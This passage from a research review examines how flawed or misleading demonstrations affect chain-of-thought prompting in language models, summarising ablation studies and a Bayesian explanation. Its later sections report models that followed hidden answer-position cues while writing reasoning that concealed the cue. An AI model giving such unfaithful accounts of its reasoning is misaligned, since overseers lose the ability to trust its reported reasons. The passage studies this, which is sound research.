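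The version with Teddy's cookies is an exception, because its question still asked about Shawn's toys. This mismatch removed more than 60 per cent of the gain, and PaLM often copied the mismatch, for example by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. The effect was smaller in larger models. With mismatched people and objects, PaLM with 540 billion weights kept 81 per cent of its gain and Codex kept 85 per cent. Without equations, however, the larger PaLM kept 87 per cent of its gain and Codex only 28 per cent, so the relative importance of patterns and text in one model may not hold for another.

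### Irrelevant and shuffled rationales

Wang and colleagues designed ablations that remove either relevance or coherence from a rationale. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers, names and topic of its own question, and coherent if later steps can build on earlier ones. They removed each property from the bridging objects (for maths, the numbers and equations), from the wording around them, and from both at once.

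The version with irrelevant numbers replaces those in the question with random ones and redoes the sums. The version with irrelevant wording takes its wording from a solution to a different problem. The incoherent version shuffles the pieces. The scores below are for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, and the rationales are shortened from the paper's.

| What they spoiled | Leah's rationale | Answer shown | Accuracy (%) |
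|---|---|---|---|
| Order of numbers | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. After eating 35, they had 42 left. | 39 | 35.8 |
| Relevance of numbers | Leah had 19 and her sister 31, so 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, and 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 | 27.5 |
| Order of wording | After eating 32, they had 42 left. At first Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 | 25.8 |
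| Relevance of wording | Patricia wants 42 inches of hair left after donating 32, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35, and 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 | 32.8 |
| Order of both | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. At first Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. Together they had 42. | 39 | 23.1 |
| Relevance of both | Patricia wants 31 inches of hair left after donating 19, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, and 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 | 11.0 |

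The same model scored 48.5 per cent with intact rationales, 39.5 with invalid ones and 15.4 with standard prompting. It therefore did worse with each of the six changes than with invalid logic, and worse than the 40.7 per cent that Kojima and colleagues got from it with the step-by-step sentence and no demonstrations. Demonstrations this damaged seem to have been less useful than just telling the model to write out steps. When the numbers and wording were both irrelevant, the model did worse even than with standard prompting.

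The model's traces explain much of this. Wang and colleagues read 20 traces that it wrote after the completely irrelevant demonstrations, and 15 had nothing to do with the question. Many were about cats and dogs or bus passengers, which they suspect are common subjects in the maths problems in its training data. After demonstrations with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 traces had incoherent wording too. So text-davinci-002 copied a wrong topic or a jumbled order from its demonstrations, although it had not copied invalid logic.

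Some of the gaps between these scores are too small to interpret. With 800 questions, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points if the results are independent, and probably somewhat less here because both prompts were tested on the same questions. Shuffled numbers (35.8) and invalid logic (39.5) are therefore hard to tell apart, as are shuffled wording (25.8) and irrelevant numbers (27.5). Shuffling the steps also makes the reasoning invalid, which may explain some of the drop in those rows.

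The other models responded differently. These are the shares of the GSM8K gain that each one kept:

| What they spoiled | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 73% | 92% | 76% | 101% |
| Order of numbers | 62% | 90% | 84% | 105% |
| Relevance of numbers | 37% | 81% | 28% | 102% |
| Order of wording | 31% | 68% | 31% | 100% |
| Relevance of wording | 53% | 93% | 25% | 103% |
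| Order of both | 23% | 40% | 41% | 101% |
| Relevance of both | −13% | 3% | 6% | 102% |

Text-davinci-003 lost little performance when the demonstrations lacked either relevant numbers or relevant wording, but lost almost all of it when they lacked both. Perhaps either one was enough to keep the model's output relevant to the question.

None of these changes to the demonstrations affected Flan-PaLM, which Google had fine-tuned on worked maths problems. It scored 21.8 per cent with standard prompting and 64.5 per cent with demonstrations that had irrelevant rationales, such as answering a question about chocolates with the wrong numbers and a story about Patricia's hair. Flan-PaLM apparently needed some rationale as a signal to write out steps, but its content made no difference.

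On the factual questions in Bamboogle, the most harmful changes were different. Irrelevant wording hurt text-davinci-002 more than any other single change, lowering its score from 45.2 to 29.4. Shuffling the names hurt PaLM most, lowering its score from 54.8 to 25.7, below the 31.0 it got with standard prompting. Irrelevant names lowered PaLM's score by only 7 points. With 125 questions, the smaller differences are unreliable, but the gap between the effects of shuffled and irrelevant names on PaLM is too large to be explained by chance alone.

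### Wrong answers in the irrelevant demonstrations

The maths demonstrations with irrelevant numbers also end with wrong answers. Leah's, for example, ends with 21, which is wrong for her question. Nearly all the invalid rationales kept the right answer. So when irrelevant numbers do more harm than invalid logic, the cause could be the numbers in the working, the wrong final answer, or both.

Two results suggest that relevance matters in its own right. The demonstrations with irrelevant wording kept the right numbers and answers, but text-davinci-002 still lost almost half its gain. After demonstrations with irrelevant numbers, the model's traces contained fewer than 60 per cent of the numbers in the question, compared with about 80 per cent after the other kinds of demonstration. Wrong final answers alone wouldn't obviously cause the model to leave the question's numbers out of its working.

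How much the wrong answers added is unknown. One way to find out would be to end the irrelevant rationale with 39 and an intact one with 21. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separates the steps from the answer in a similar way, but in reasoning traces rather than demonstrations. In its test set of 500 GSM8K problems, the intermediate steps are correct and only the sentence stating the answer is wrong. Another test deletes that sentence and leaves the steps unchanged.

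### Blank and miscalculated steps

In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) left out parts of the calculation. In one version of Leah's problem, the rationale has a blank where 74 should be, so it reads "32+42=_" and then "_-35=39". In another, both equations are blank, leaving only the words and the final answer. They also tried miscalculated steps, equations from other demonstrations, and correct equations with no words.

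They tested GPT-3, text-davinci-002, its predecessor text-davinci-001, and OPT, a model of similar size from Meta. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K problems.

| Demonstrations | OPT | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Full rationale | 32.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| Intermediate result blank | 19.0 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
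| Both equations blank | 10.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| Miscalculated | 18.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Equations from other problems | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Equations without words | 8.0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |

All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. But hiding one intermediate result in the demonstrations removed about 90 per cent of text-davinci-002's gain, even though the rest of the rationale and the answer were correct. A likely reason is that the model left the same gap in its own trace and then had to do several steps at once. This would fit the finding that rationales placed after the answer are useless, because in both cases the model would have to answer without the intermediate result written down.

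On easier tasks, the strongest model could fill in a missing part of the reasoning. Text-davinci-002 scored 100 per cent on joining the last letters of two words, whether the demonstrations hid the individual letters or the joining step. The weaker models could not do this, but they could combine demonstrations that were missing different parts. GPT-3 scored 16.0 per cent when all demonstrations hid the letters and 49.5 per cent when all hid the joining. When half hid one and half the other, it scored 56.5 per cent, close to its 59.0 per cent with full rationales. A step therefore doesn't have to appear in every demonstration, which may be one reason isolated mistakes in a prompt do little damage.

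The results for equations without words look inconsistent with the earlier ones. Text-davinci-002 kept 61 per cent of its gain and GPT-3 kept 65 per cent, whereas LaMDA and the smaller PaLM had kept nothing on GSM8K. The form of the equations may partly explain the difference. Ye and colleagues wrote Leah's solution as two equations, with the total of 74 in between. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put Shawn's whole problem into a single expression, as LaMDA did with the ping pong scores. Removing the words may do less harm when the equations already divide the problem into steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because OPT kept only 9 per cent of its gain with the same two-step equations.

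The effect of miscalculated steps is harder to explain. They left text-davinci-002 ten points below standard prompting in this experiment. But when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh gave the same model false sums such as 5 + 3 = 7, it scored 52.4 per cent, compared with 46.9 with the correct versions. Ye and colleagues carried each error through to the end, so that Leah's 32 + 42 became 62 and her answer became 27. The model would do badly if it imitated either the careless addition or the wrong answer, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. In the task about athletes, naming the wrong sport cut the smaller PaLM's score from 93.7 to 46.0 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

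Ye and colleagues concluded that models follow the reasoning in their demonstrations, at least to some extent. This is compatible with the results from invalid rationales, because an invalid rationale still shows a complete sequence of equations, each with a result. A model can copy that layout and fill it with valid reasoning. If the demonstrations have blanks where results should be, a model that copies their layout leaves out the results too.

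### Longer and shorter rationales

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, argued that the number of steps matters more than whether they are correct. They had GPT-4 add steps to the rationales, such as repeating the question, summing up progress, writing an equation or checking the answer. Lengthening hand-written demonstrations this way raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.7 to 70.1 per cent, and lengthening automatically generated ones raised it from 65.8 to 78.8 per cent. When they had GPT-4 merge neighbouring sentences instead, accuracy fell to about the level without demonstrations.

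However, the extra steps added not only length but also useful methods the model could imitate, such as checking an answer and setting up an equation. Jin and colleagues also reported results for whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would with a fixed number. On a set of problems that each need a single equation, accuracy with the hand-written demonstrations fell from 92.1 to 89.0 per cent when they had more steps.

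Other experiments suggest that rationales can be shortened without much harm if they keep their steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh cut more than a fifth of the text while trying to keep everything with a clear function. On GSM8K, accuracy rose slightly for the larger PaLM, from 60.8 to 63.2 per cent, and fell slightly for Codex, from 65.6 to 62.5. Wei and colleagues tested deliberately concise rationales written by one of their annotators. With these, LaMDA's accuracy fell from 14.3 to 11.1 per cent on GSM8K but was a little higher on the three easier datasets.

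The claim that correctness matters less rests on a very mild test. Jin and colleagues put one error in each demonstration. In their published maths example, the rationale contains "10 + 8 = 48" and then gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, in the next sentence, so a reader would take the error for a typing mistake. Even so, they found that a single wrong step often disrupted the reasoning in the coin task.

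In a smaller test in the same paper that bears more directly on relevance, Jin and colleagues altered the questions in the demonstrations so that they no longer matched the rationales. One question has Wendy uploading 66 pictures and putting 89 of them in an album, while its rationale starts with 54 pictures. With hand-written demonstrations, the mismatch lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's GSM8K accuracy only from 64.7 to 62.1 per cent. Text-davinci-002 had lost 21 points when the numbers in its rationales didn't match the questions.

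The newer model scored 64.1 per cent with just the step-by-step sentence and no demonstrations, and intact demonstrations added only 0.6 points. Damaging the demonstrations could therefore remove almost no benefit, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model was better at ignoring the mismatch.

### Ranking the components

For maths problems, the evidence supports a rough ranking of these properties by how much harm their loss does, from most to least. Some neighbouring ranks could easily be swapped.

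| Property of the rationale | Effect of losing it | How firm the rank is |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of numbers and wording together | The gain disappears | Fairly firm. Three of four models agree, but their demonstrations also had wrong answers. |
| Written-out intermediate results | Most of the gain usually goes | Moderate. Test sets were small, and strong models could fill gaps in easy tasks. |
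| Order of the wording | A third to two thirds of the gain goes | Moderate. It did more harm than shuffling the numbers in all three models that were sensitive to either. |
| Relevance of numbers or wording alone | From under a tenth to three quarters of the gain goes | Weak. The numbers mattered more to two models and the wording slightly more to PaLM. |
| Order of the numbers | About as harmful as invalid logic | Fairly firm for maths, but shuffled names were very harmful to PaLM on factual questions. |
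| Particular numbers, if question and rationale match | Little or no loss | Firm for maths. It fails for athletes and dates. |

The importance of including any words at all can't be ranked consistently, because models shown only equations kept anywhere from none to two thirds of their GSM8K gain. The number of steps can't be ranked either until someone varies it without adding new methods to the rationales.

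The ranking describes models released between 2020 and 2023. Replications of these component-by-component tests on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the ranking may not carry over. Flan-PaLM's training made its performance on GSM8K insensitive to every change, and intact demonstrations raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by less than a point over the step-by-step sentence alone. For models like these, ablating the demonstrations can't show which components matter more on this kind of problem.

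## Demonstration flaws that do change the answer

Most of the experiments so far used school maths and common knowledge, which the models' training had already covered. Other researchers have chosen tasks where the model has to infer the rule from the prompt, or have changed something other than the reasoning, such as the order of the answer options. Some of these changes lowered models' scores by more than 40 points.

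### Stray steps in an unfamiliar procedure

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted extra sentences into valid rationales without changing the original steps, the question or the answer. Their test set, NoRa, has 26,391 questions of three types, which ask the model to add numbers in base 9 or base 11, turn a command such as "turn around right" into a sequence of actions, or work out a family relation, such as who your aunt's sister's mother is.

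An irrelevant insertion is true but useless. For example, after a step that gives the digit 5, one rationale adds that there are five oceans on Earth. An inaccurate insertion looks like part of the working, such as "5 + 9 = 14" in the same place, which has no role in the addition. "Inaccurate" is a loose label here, because that sum is correct in base 10, which the rationale uses for its intermediate sums. In the command task, the inaccurate insertions misstate what a command means.

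Zhou and colleagues set the chance of an insertion after each genuine step at 30, 50 or 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a base-9 rationale has 8 genuine steps and about 6 inserted ones. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at that setting, with three demonstrations in the prompt.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
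| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Commands, same length as the examples | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Commands, longer than the examples | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |

Across all tasks and noise levels, irrelevant insertions lowered scores by 1.4 to 19.8 points and inaccurate ones by 2.2 to 40.4. The largest loss of each type was in base 9, where inaccurate insertions removed the entire gain from having demonstrations.

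GPT-3.5 could hardly add in base 9 or base 11 on its own, but the unfamiliarity of the rule doesn't explain the results on the other tasks well. The model was about as bad at the commands without demonstrations, yet it kept nearly 60 per cent of its gain on the shorter ones. The family questions rely on ordinary knowledge, yet the inaccurate insertions pushed the model almost 12 points below its score with no demonstrations. The amount of noise doesn't explain the difference either, because extra steps made up about 44 per cent of the rationale in every task. Perhaps a stray sum is easier to mistake for a real step in an addition than a stray definition is in a list of commands, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

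More demonstrations made the problem worse in base 9. Going from one demonstration to five raised accuracy from 24.8 to 50.5 per cent with clean rationales, but lowered it from 11.3 to 5.7 per cent with the noisiest inaccurate ones. Zhou and colleagues used random sampling for most of their tests, but the loss remained when they turned it off. The model then scored 61.0 per cent with clean rationales and 5.0 per cent with the noisiest inaccurate ones.

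Another test swapped whole rationales between the three demonstrations, so each question came with the working for a different sum. Base-9 accuracy fell only to 34.5 per cent, which preserved 70 per cent of the gain. A swapped rationale has the wrong digits for its question but still shows a complete and correct base-9 addition. When the model doesn't know a procedure, it seems to matter more that the example is intact than that it matches the question.

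The stronger model lost more accuracy when the rationales were noisy. Gemini-Pro scored 88.0 per cent in base 9 with clean rationales and lost 66.8 points with a medium level of inaccurate noise. Llama-2-70B never lost more than 2.2 points at that level, but its base 9 score could not fall far because it was only 4.9 per cent even with clean rationales.

GPT-3.5 could often repair the noisy rationales when it had a clean demonstration to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues gave it one, had it rewrite the noisy rationales to match, and took a vote over several answers. This raised its base-9 score with the noisiest inaccurate rationales from 6.0 to 48.4 per cent. Some of the improvement must come from the voting and the extra demonstration, because the same method also raised the score with clean rationales from 46.4 to 60.7 per cent.

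### One bad example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied an even simpler flaw, a single wrong answer. In one of their tasks, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. One prompt contains these four demonstrations:

8 ? 6 = 14  
3 ? 5 = 8  
7 ? 2 = 5  
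9 ? 4 = 13

In one task, the model has to solve 6 ? 3. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the sensible answer is 9. A second task uses invented words. Three demonstrations say that "zandolex" means purple, and one says it means blue.

The four models tested, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, scored 32 to 42 per cent on the operator task without demonstrations, which is roughly chance. With four clean demonstrations they scored 83 to 99 per cent. Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across both tasks, and by 58 points in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the prompt included seven correct demonstrations alongside the corrupted one.

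The models were often following the bad example. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the corrupted operator 81 per cent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. A random choice between the two possible wrong operators would match about half the time.

Jiao and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal activity. They found signs of both rules in the early and middle layers, and a clear preference for one only in the last few. Accuracy improved by up to 11 per cent in relative terms when they switched off five to ten of the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that reacted most to the bad example, but fell when they switched off random heads.

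This result limits the idea that isolated mistakes do little damage. Random labels usually did little harm in the tests by Min and colleagues, but their models could already recognize, for instance, a positive review. However, the demonstrations in the operator task have no rationales, so the experiment shows the effect of a wrong answer, not of wrong reasoning. It also provides little evidence about large models.

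### Correct demonstrations that mislead

A demonstration can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it contains no mistakes. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Llama-3-8B in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*. In the test problem, Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes, so she can fill 4 pans. The model got this right after a demonstration about the price of bicycle parts. When the demonstration was instead about Jenn, who keeps her savings in 5 jars of 160 quarters each, the model multiplied Mary's 6 jars by 160 and answered 10 pans.

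The model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with 45 different prompts, each containing one demonstration from the training set. Average accuracy was 67.7 per cent, and the best and worst prompts were only 4 points apart. But the model was consistently right on just 146 questions and consistently wrong on 52. On the other 85 per cent, its answers changed between right and wrong depending on the demonstration.

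That figure overstates the model's fragility, because the model got 347 of the changeable questions right more than 90 per cent of the time. Still, it shows that a stable average can hide many changes to individual answers. It also makes the 62 questions that text-davinci-002 got right only with invalid rationales look less remarkable, since replacing one valid demonstration with another can have the same kind of effect.

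Yan and colleagues read 180 of the errors on those 347 questions. In 17, the model had taken information from the demonstration, as with Jenn's jars. The rest were wrong calculations (41), wrong steps (57) and endless repetition (65). They estimate that distraction by the demonstration caused about 60 per cent of the errors, but they based this on examining the model's attention closely in at most a few dozen cases. When they blocked the model's attention to the suspect words and symbols, accuracy on GSM8K with four demonstrations rose only from 70.3 to 71.2 per cent. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, it rose from 40.9 to 46.9 per cent, though that test has only 254 questions.

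Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, deliberately made correct demonstrations misleading. They gave models 32 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. They edited some to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. The table shows accuracy on ordinary, unedited reviews. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

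| Model | No demonstrations | None edited | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Llama-2-7B could do this task almost perfectly on its own, but 32 correct examples reduced its accuracy to near chance. Editing half of the examples did little harm, so the damage came mostly from prompts where nearly every example had the same reversal. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model starts to treat the reversal as part of the task and applies it to ordinary reviews. A control supports this explanation: when they replaced all the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B still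 scored 85.6 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1 per cent.

The largest recent models were hardly affected, but larger models weren't always more robust. When all the examples were edited, Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6 per cent, while the smaller Llama-2-13B fell only to 97.3 per cent.

In a second experiment, closer to the ablations of rationales, they added distracting facts to the questions in eight logic demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but left the rationales and answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5 to 67.6 per cent, losing more than a third of its gain from the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent, slightly below its score without demonstrations. Gemma-4-31B lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B only half a point.

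### When the right option is always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed only the order of the answer options in the demonstrations, so that the right answer was always (A). If Leah's problem were multiple choice, with 39 and 74 as the options, they would list 39 as (A). The questions, rationales and answers are all still correct. The model then gets a new question whose right answer may be a different letter.

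Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in the favoured position. When that option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed reasoning to support it and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, note that Turpin and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user suggests an answer, so the 36 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the reordering.

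This is the reverse of the result with invalid logic, where the reasoning in the demonstrations was wrong but the models mostly answered as if it had been right. Here, all the reasoning is right, and the answer changes because of a pattern that appears in none of the rationales. Checking the demonstrations for mistakes would not reveal the pattern, and neither would reading the model's trace, which contains an argument for (A) but no sign of why the model favoured it.

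The experiment also tests faithfulness, because Turpin and colleagues introduced one cause of the model's answers themselves and so knew what it was. If a model answers (C) when the options in the demonstrations are in mixed order and (A) when the right one always comes first, the order made the difference, and a trace that gives only other reasons leaves out a cause. The written argument may still have played a part, since the pattern could have biased the model towards arguing for (A) and the argument could then have led to the answer, but the trace still doesn't tell the reader about the pattern.

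### Later versions of the test

Chua and Evans used a more visible pattern. Their demonstrations were easy questions with a black square next to the right option, and the test question had a square next to an option that might be wrong. They counted how often the trace mentioned the square's influence, using only cases where the square had changed the model's answer. For three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, the rates were 17, 25 and 35 per cent. The highest rate among the ordinary models was 3 per cent.

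In another test, the prompt contained one wrongly labelled demonstration, the same question again, and a warning that some labels might be wrong. Among responses that repeated the wrong label, 49 per cent from Gemini's reasoning model acknowledged the demonstration's influence, compared with 2 per cent from the best non-reasoning model.

This improvement doesn't seem to extend to the order of the options. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) repeated the original test on some of the same tasks, with the right answer always first. Both reasoning and ordinary models rarely mentioned the pattern. They mentioned marks next to the right answer more often, and cultural references or slanted wording more often still. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models admit to using a cue when using it looks reasonable. A mark could plausibly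 be a hint from the user, but "the answer was (A) last time" is hard to defend as a reason.

They also tested models that can read images and found that many were sensitive to cues such as option order even with no demonstrations in the prompt. Biased demonstrations didn't significantly increase the effect for most of these models, so some of a model's preference for a position may come from its training rather than from the examples.

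On newer models, the pattern may have no effect. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical demonstrations in which the answer was always (B), followed by 100 exam questions. When (B) was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but that is an omission only if the pattern influenced the answers.

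This was an easy test to pass. Three answers in the same position could be a coincidence, and the models got roughly 90 per cent of the questions right. The same models often followed an explicit wrong hint, so other cues could still sway them. A fairer comparison with 2023 would use more demonstrations and questions that current models find difficult.

### Why the invalid maths rationales did less harm

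The invalid rationales for GSM8K lowered text-davinci-002's score by nine points and barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One difference from base-9 addition is how much the models depended on the demonstrations. Text-davinci-002 could solve many GSM8K problems with only the step-by-step sentence, while GPT-3.5 could hardly add in base 9 without examples. A model that has already learned a method can still use it when the examples are bad, but it has learned much less that would help in base 9 or with an unknown operator.

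Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7B could already classify film reviews and still failed. Those demonstrations consistently reversed the sentiment, a pattern the model could apply to a new question. "Choose (A)" and "subtract" are also easy to apply. The invalid rationale for Leah's problem provides no such rule, because its method needs the answer in advance. The other hand-written rationales contain different errors, so together they don't suggest a usable rule either. This may be why systematic flaws tend to do more damage than unrelated errors.

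Accuracy fell in NoRa, the edited reviews, the problem about Jenn's jars and the reordered options, even though the demonstrations' final answers were correct. Wrong answers matter most when answers are the only evidence of the rule, as in the operator task.

Stronger models are also less affected by flawed demonstrations, but mainly on tasks they can do without help. Large recent models were unaffected by the edited reviews and the medical answers at (B). In base 9, however, Gemini-Pro lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5 because clean demonstrations had helped it more.

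These experiments differ in model, task and type of flaw, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. A more direct test would insert the same stray sums into demonstrations of base-10 and base-9 addition and give both to the same model. If familiarity protects a model, its accuracy should stay about the same in base 10 but drop sharply in base 9.

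## Why flawed demonstrations work, and why newer models need them less

The usual explanation for these results is elicitation, which Min and colleagues had already proposed for demonstrations with random labels. Wang and colleagues extended it to their invalid rationales, suggesting that text-davinci-002 had learned to reason before it was prompted and that the demonstrations mainly got it to write relevant steps in order. Leah's invalid rationale also has relevant steps in order, so it works almost as well as the valid one.

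As stated, the idea is hard to test because it lacks a limit on how many flaws a prompt can contain before the model goes wrong. A mathematical version provides that limit.

### Working out which task is in the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model infers what kind of text it has been given, as it had to do during training. In their example, the training text includes many short biographies, which go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". A model that recognises the pattern continues with "Polish". It learned Curie's nationality in training, and the examples only showed that a nationality should come next.

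The theory treats the model's output as an average over all the tasks the prompt might contain:

p(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The first factor is what the model would write if it knew the task. The second is how probable that task is given the prompt, and Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) × p(prompt | task)

Here p(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training, and p(prompt | task) measures how well the task accounts for the examples. Each new example multiplies the second part by another factor, so the evidence compounds while the prior stays fixed. For an idealised kind of training text, Xie and colleagues proved that the right task wins as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that each example has to reveal more about the task than the unnatural joins between examples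 obscure. (Ordinary documents don't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name.)

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text with five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training text had only one pattern or when the prompt followed a pattern missing from training. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. These examples had no rationales, so applying the equation to chain-of-thought prompts extends the theory beyond what they tested.

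### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a model chooses between two tasks, "solve the problem correctly" and "write invalid steps". Most worked solutions in its training text were sound, so it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of solving correctly. Each invalid demonstration is ten times as likely under the second task as under the first, so it cuts the odds tenfold:

odds after *n* invalid demonstrations = 1,000,000 ÷ 10ⁿ

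| Invalid demonstrations | Odds for "solve correctly" | Probability of "solve correctly" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

Three invalid demonstrations barely change the model's behaviour, but eight reverse it, with most of the change happening between the fifth and the seventh. An experimenter who tried only three would conclude that validity doesn't matter.

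The real numbers must be different for text-davinci-002, which was given eight invalid demonstrations and still produced valid traces. If each demonstration had only halved the odds, they would still have been about 3,900 to 1 after all eight. A shift that small is plausible because the hand-written rationales contained different errors. Demonstrations that share one error, like the edited film reviews, should shift the odds faster.

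The calculation implies that the content of demonstrations should matter less for a more capable model, because it starts with higher odds in favour of correct solutions to problems it knows. Content should matter more on an unfamiliar task, where the right method has a low prior or is missing from the model's options. Because the evidence compounds, flawed demonstrations should also do more harm as their number grows, even if the first few are harmless.

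### Forty bad examples instead of four

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, directly tested the effect of the number of demonstrations on models that included Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4 write 40 extra demonstrations for each of three tasks, then corrupted either the rationales or the final answers. In the maths rationales they swapped the operators, so that 32 + 42 = 74 would become 32 − 42 = 74. In the date rationales they moved the dates by 30 days, and in the coin task they changed "flipped" to "not flipped".

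With four or five demonstrations, clean and corrupted prompts produced nearly the same accuracy, as they had in 2022. The gap widened with more demonstrations. With 40 false rationales, accuracy fell by half on GSM8K and the date questions.

Accuracy in the coin task hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model could link questions to answers without the working, because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations gave the correct ones. When they corrupted the answers instead, accuracy fell most in the coin task, because the model learned to swap yes and no. Earlier research had found that only models with more than 66 billion weights could learn this kind of reversal from a prompt.

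The invented example follows this pattern, but the false maths rationales all shared the same kind of error, so their number may not be the only cause.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on two reasoning models with geometry problems. They kept every question and answer but replaced every rationale with the one from the first demonstration. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

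| Model | Rationales | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matched | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same one throughout | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matched | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same one throughout | 67.0 | 70.6 |

The losses at 128 demonstrations are weaker evidence than Chung and colleagues suggest when they call them clear and conclude that the models use the steps in the demonstrations. The scores are consistent with a test of 479 questions, which would mean that with wrong rationales Qwen3-8B got 6 fewer questions right and Qwen3-14B got 12 fewer. Chance could explain either loss. Even with wrong rationales, Qwen3-8B kept 87 per cent of the improvement from adding 112 demonstrations and Qwen3-14B kept 51 per cent, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than correct rationales, such as the questions and answers.

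### Familiarity and ability

NoRa supports the prediction about unfamiliar tasks, since stray sums in the demonstrations wiped out GPT-3.5's gain in base-9 addition. The role of ability is more complicated, though stronger models do tend to depend less on content when the problems are familiar. Flan-PaLM, which was trained on worked maths, was unaffected by every ablation on GSM8K.

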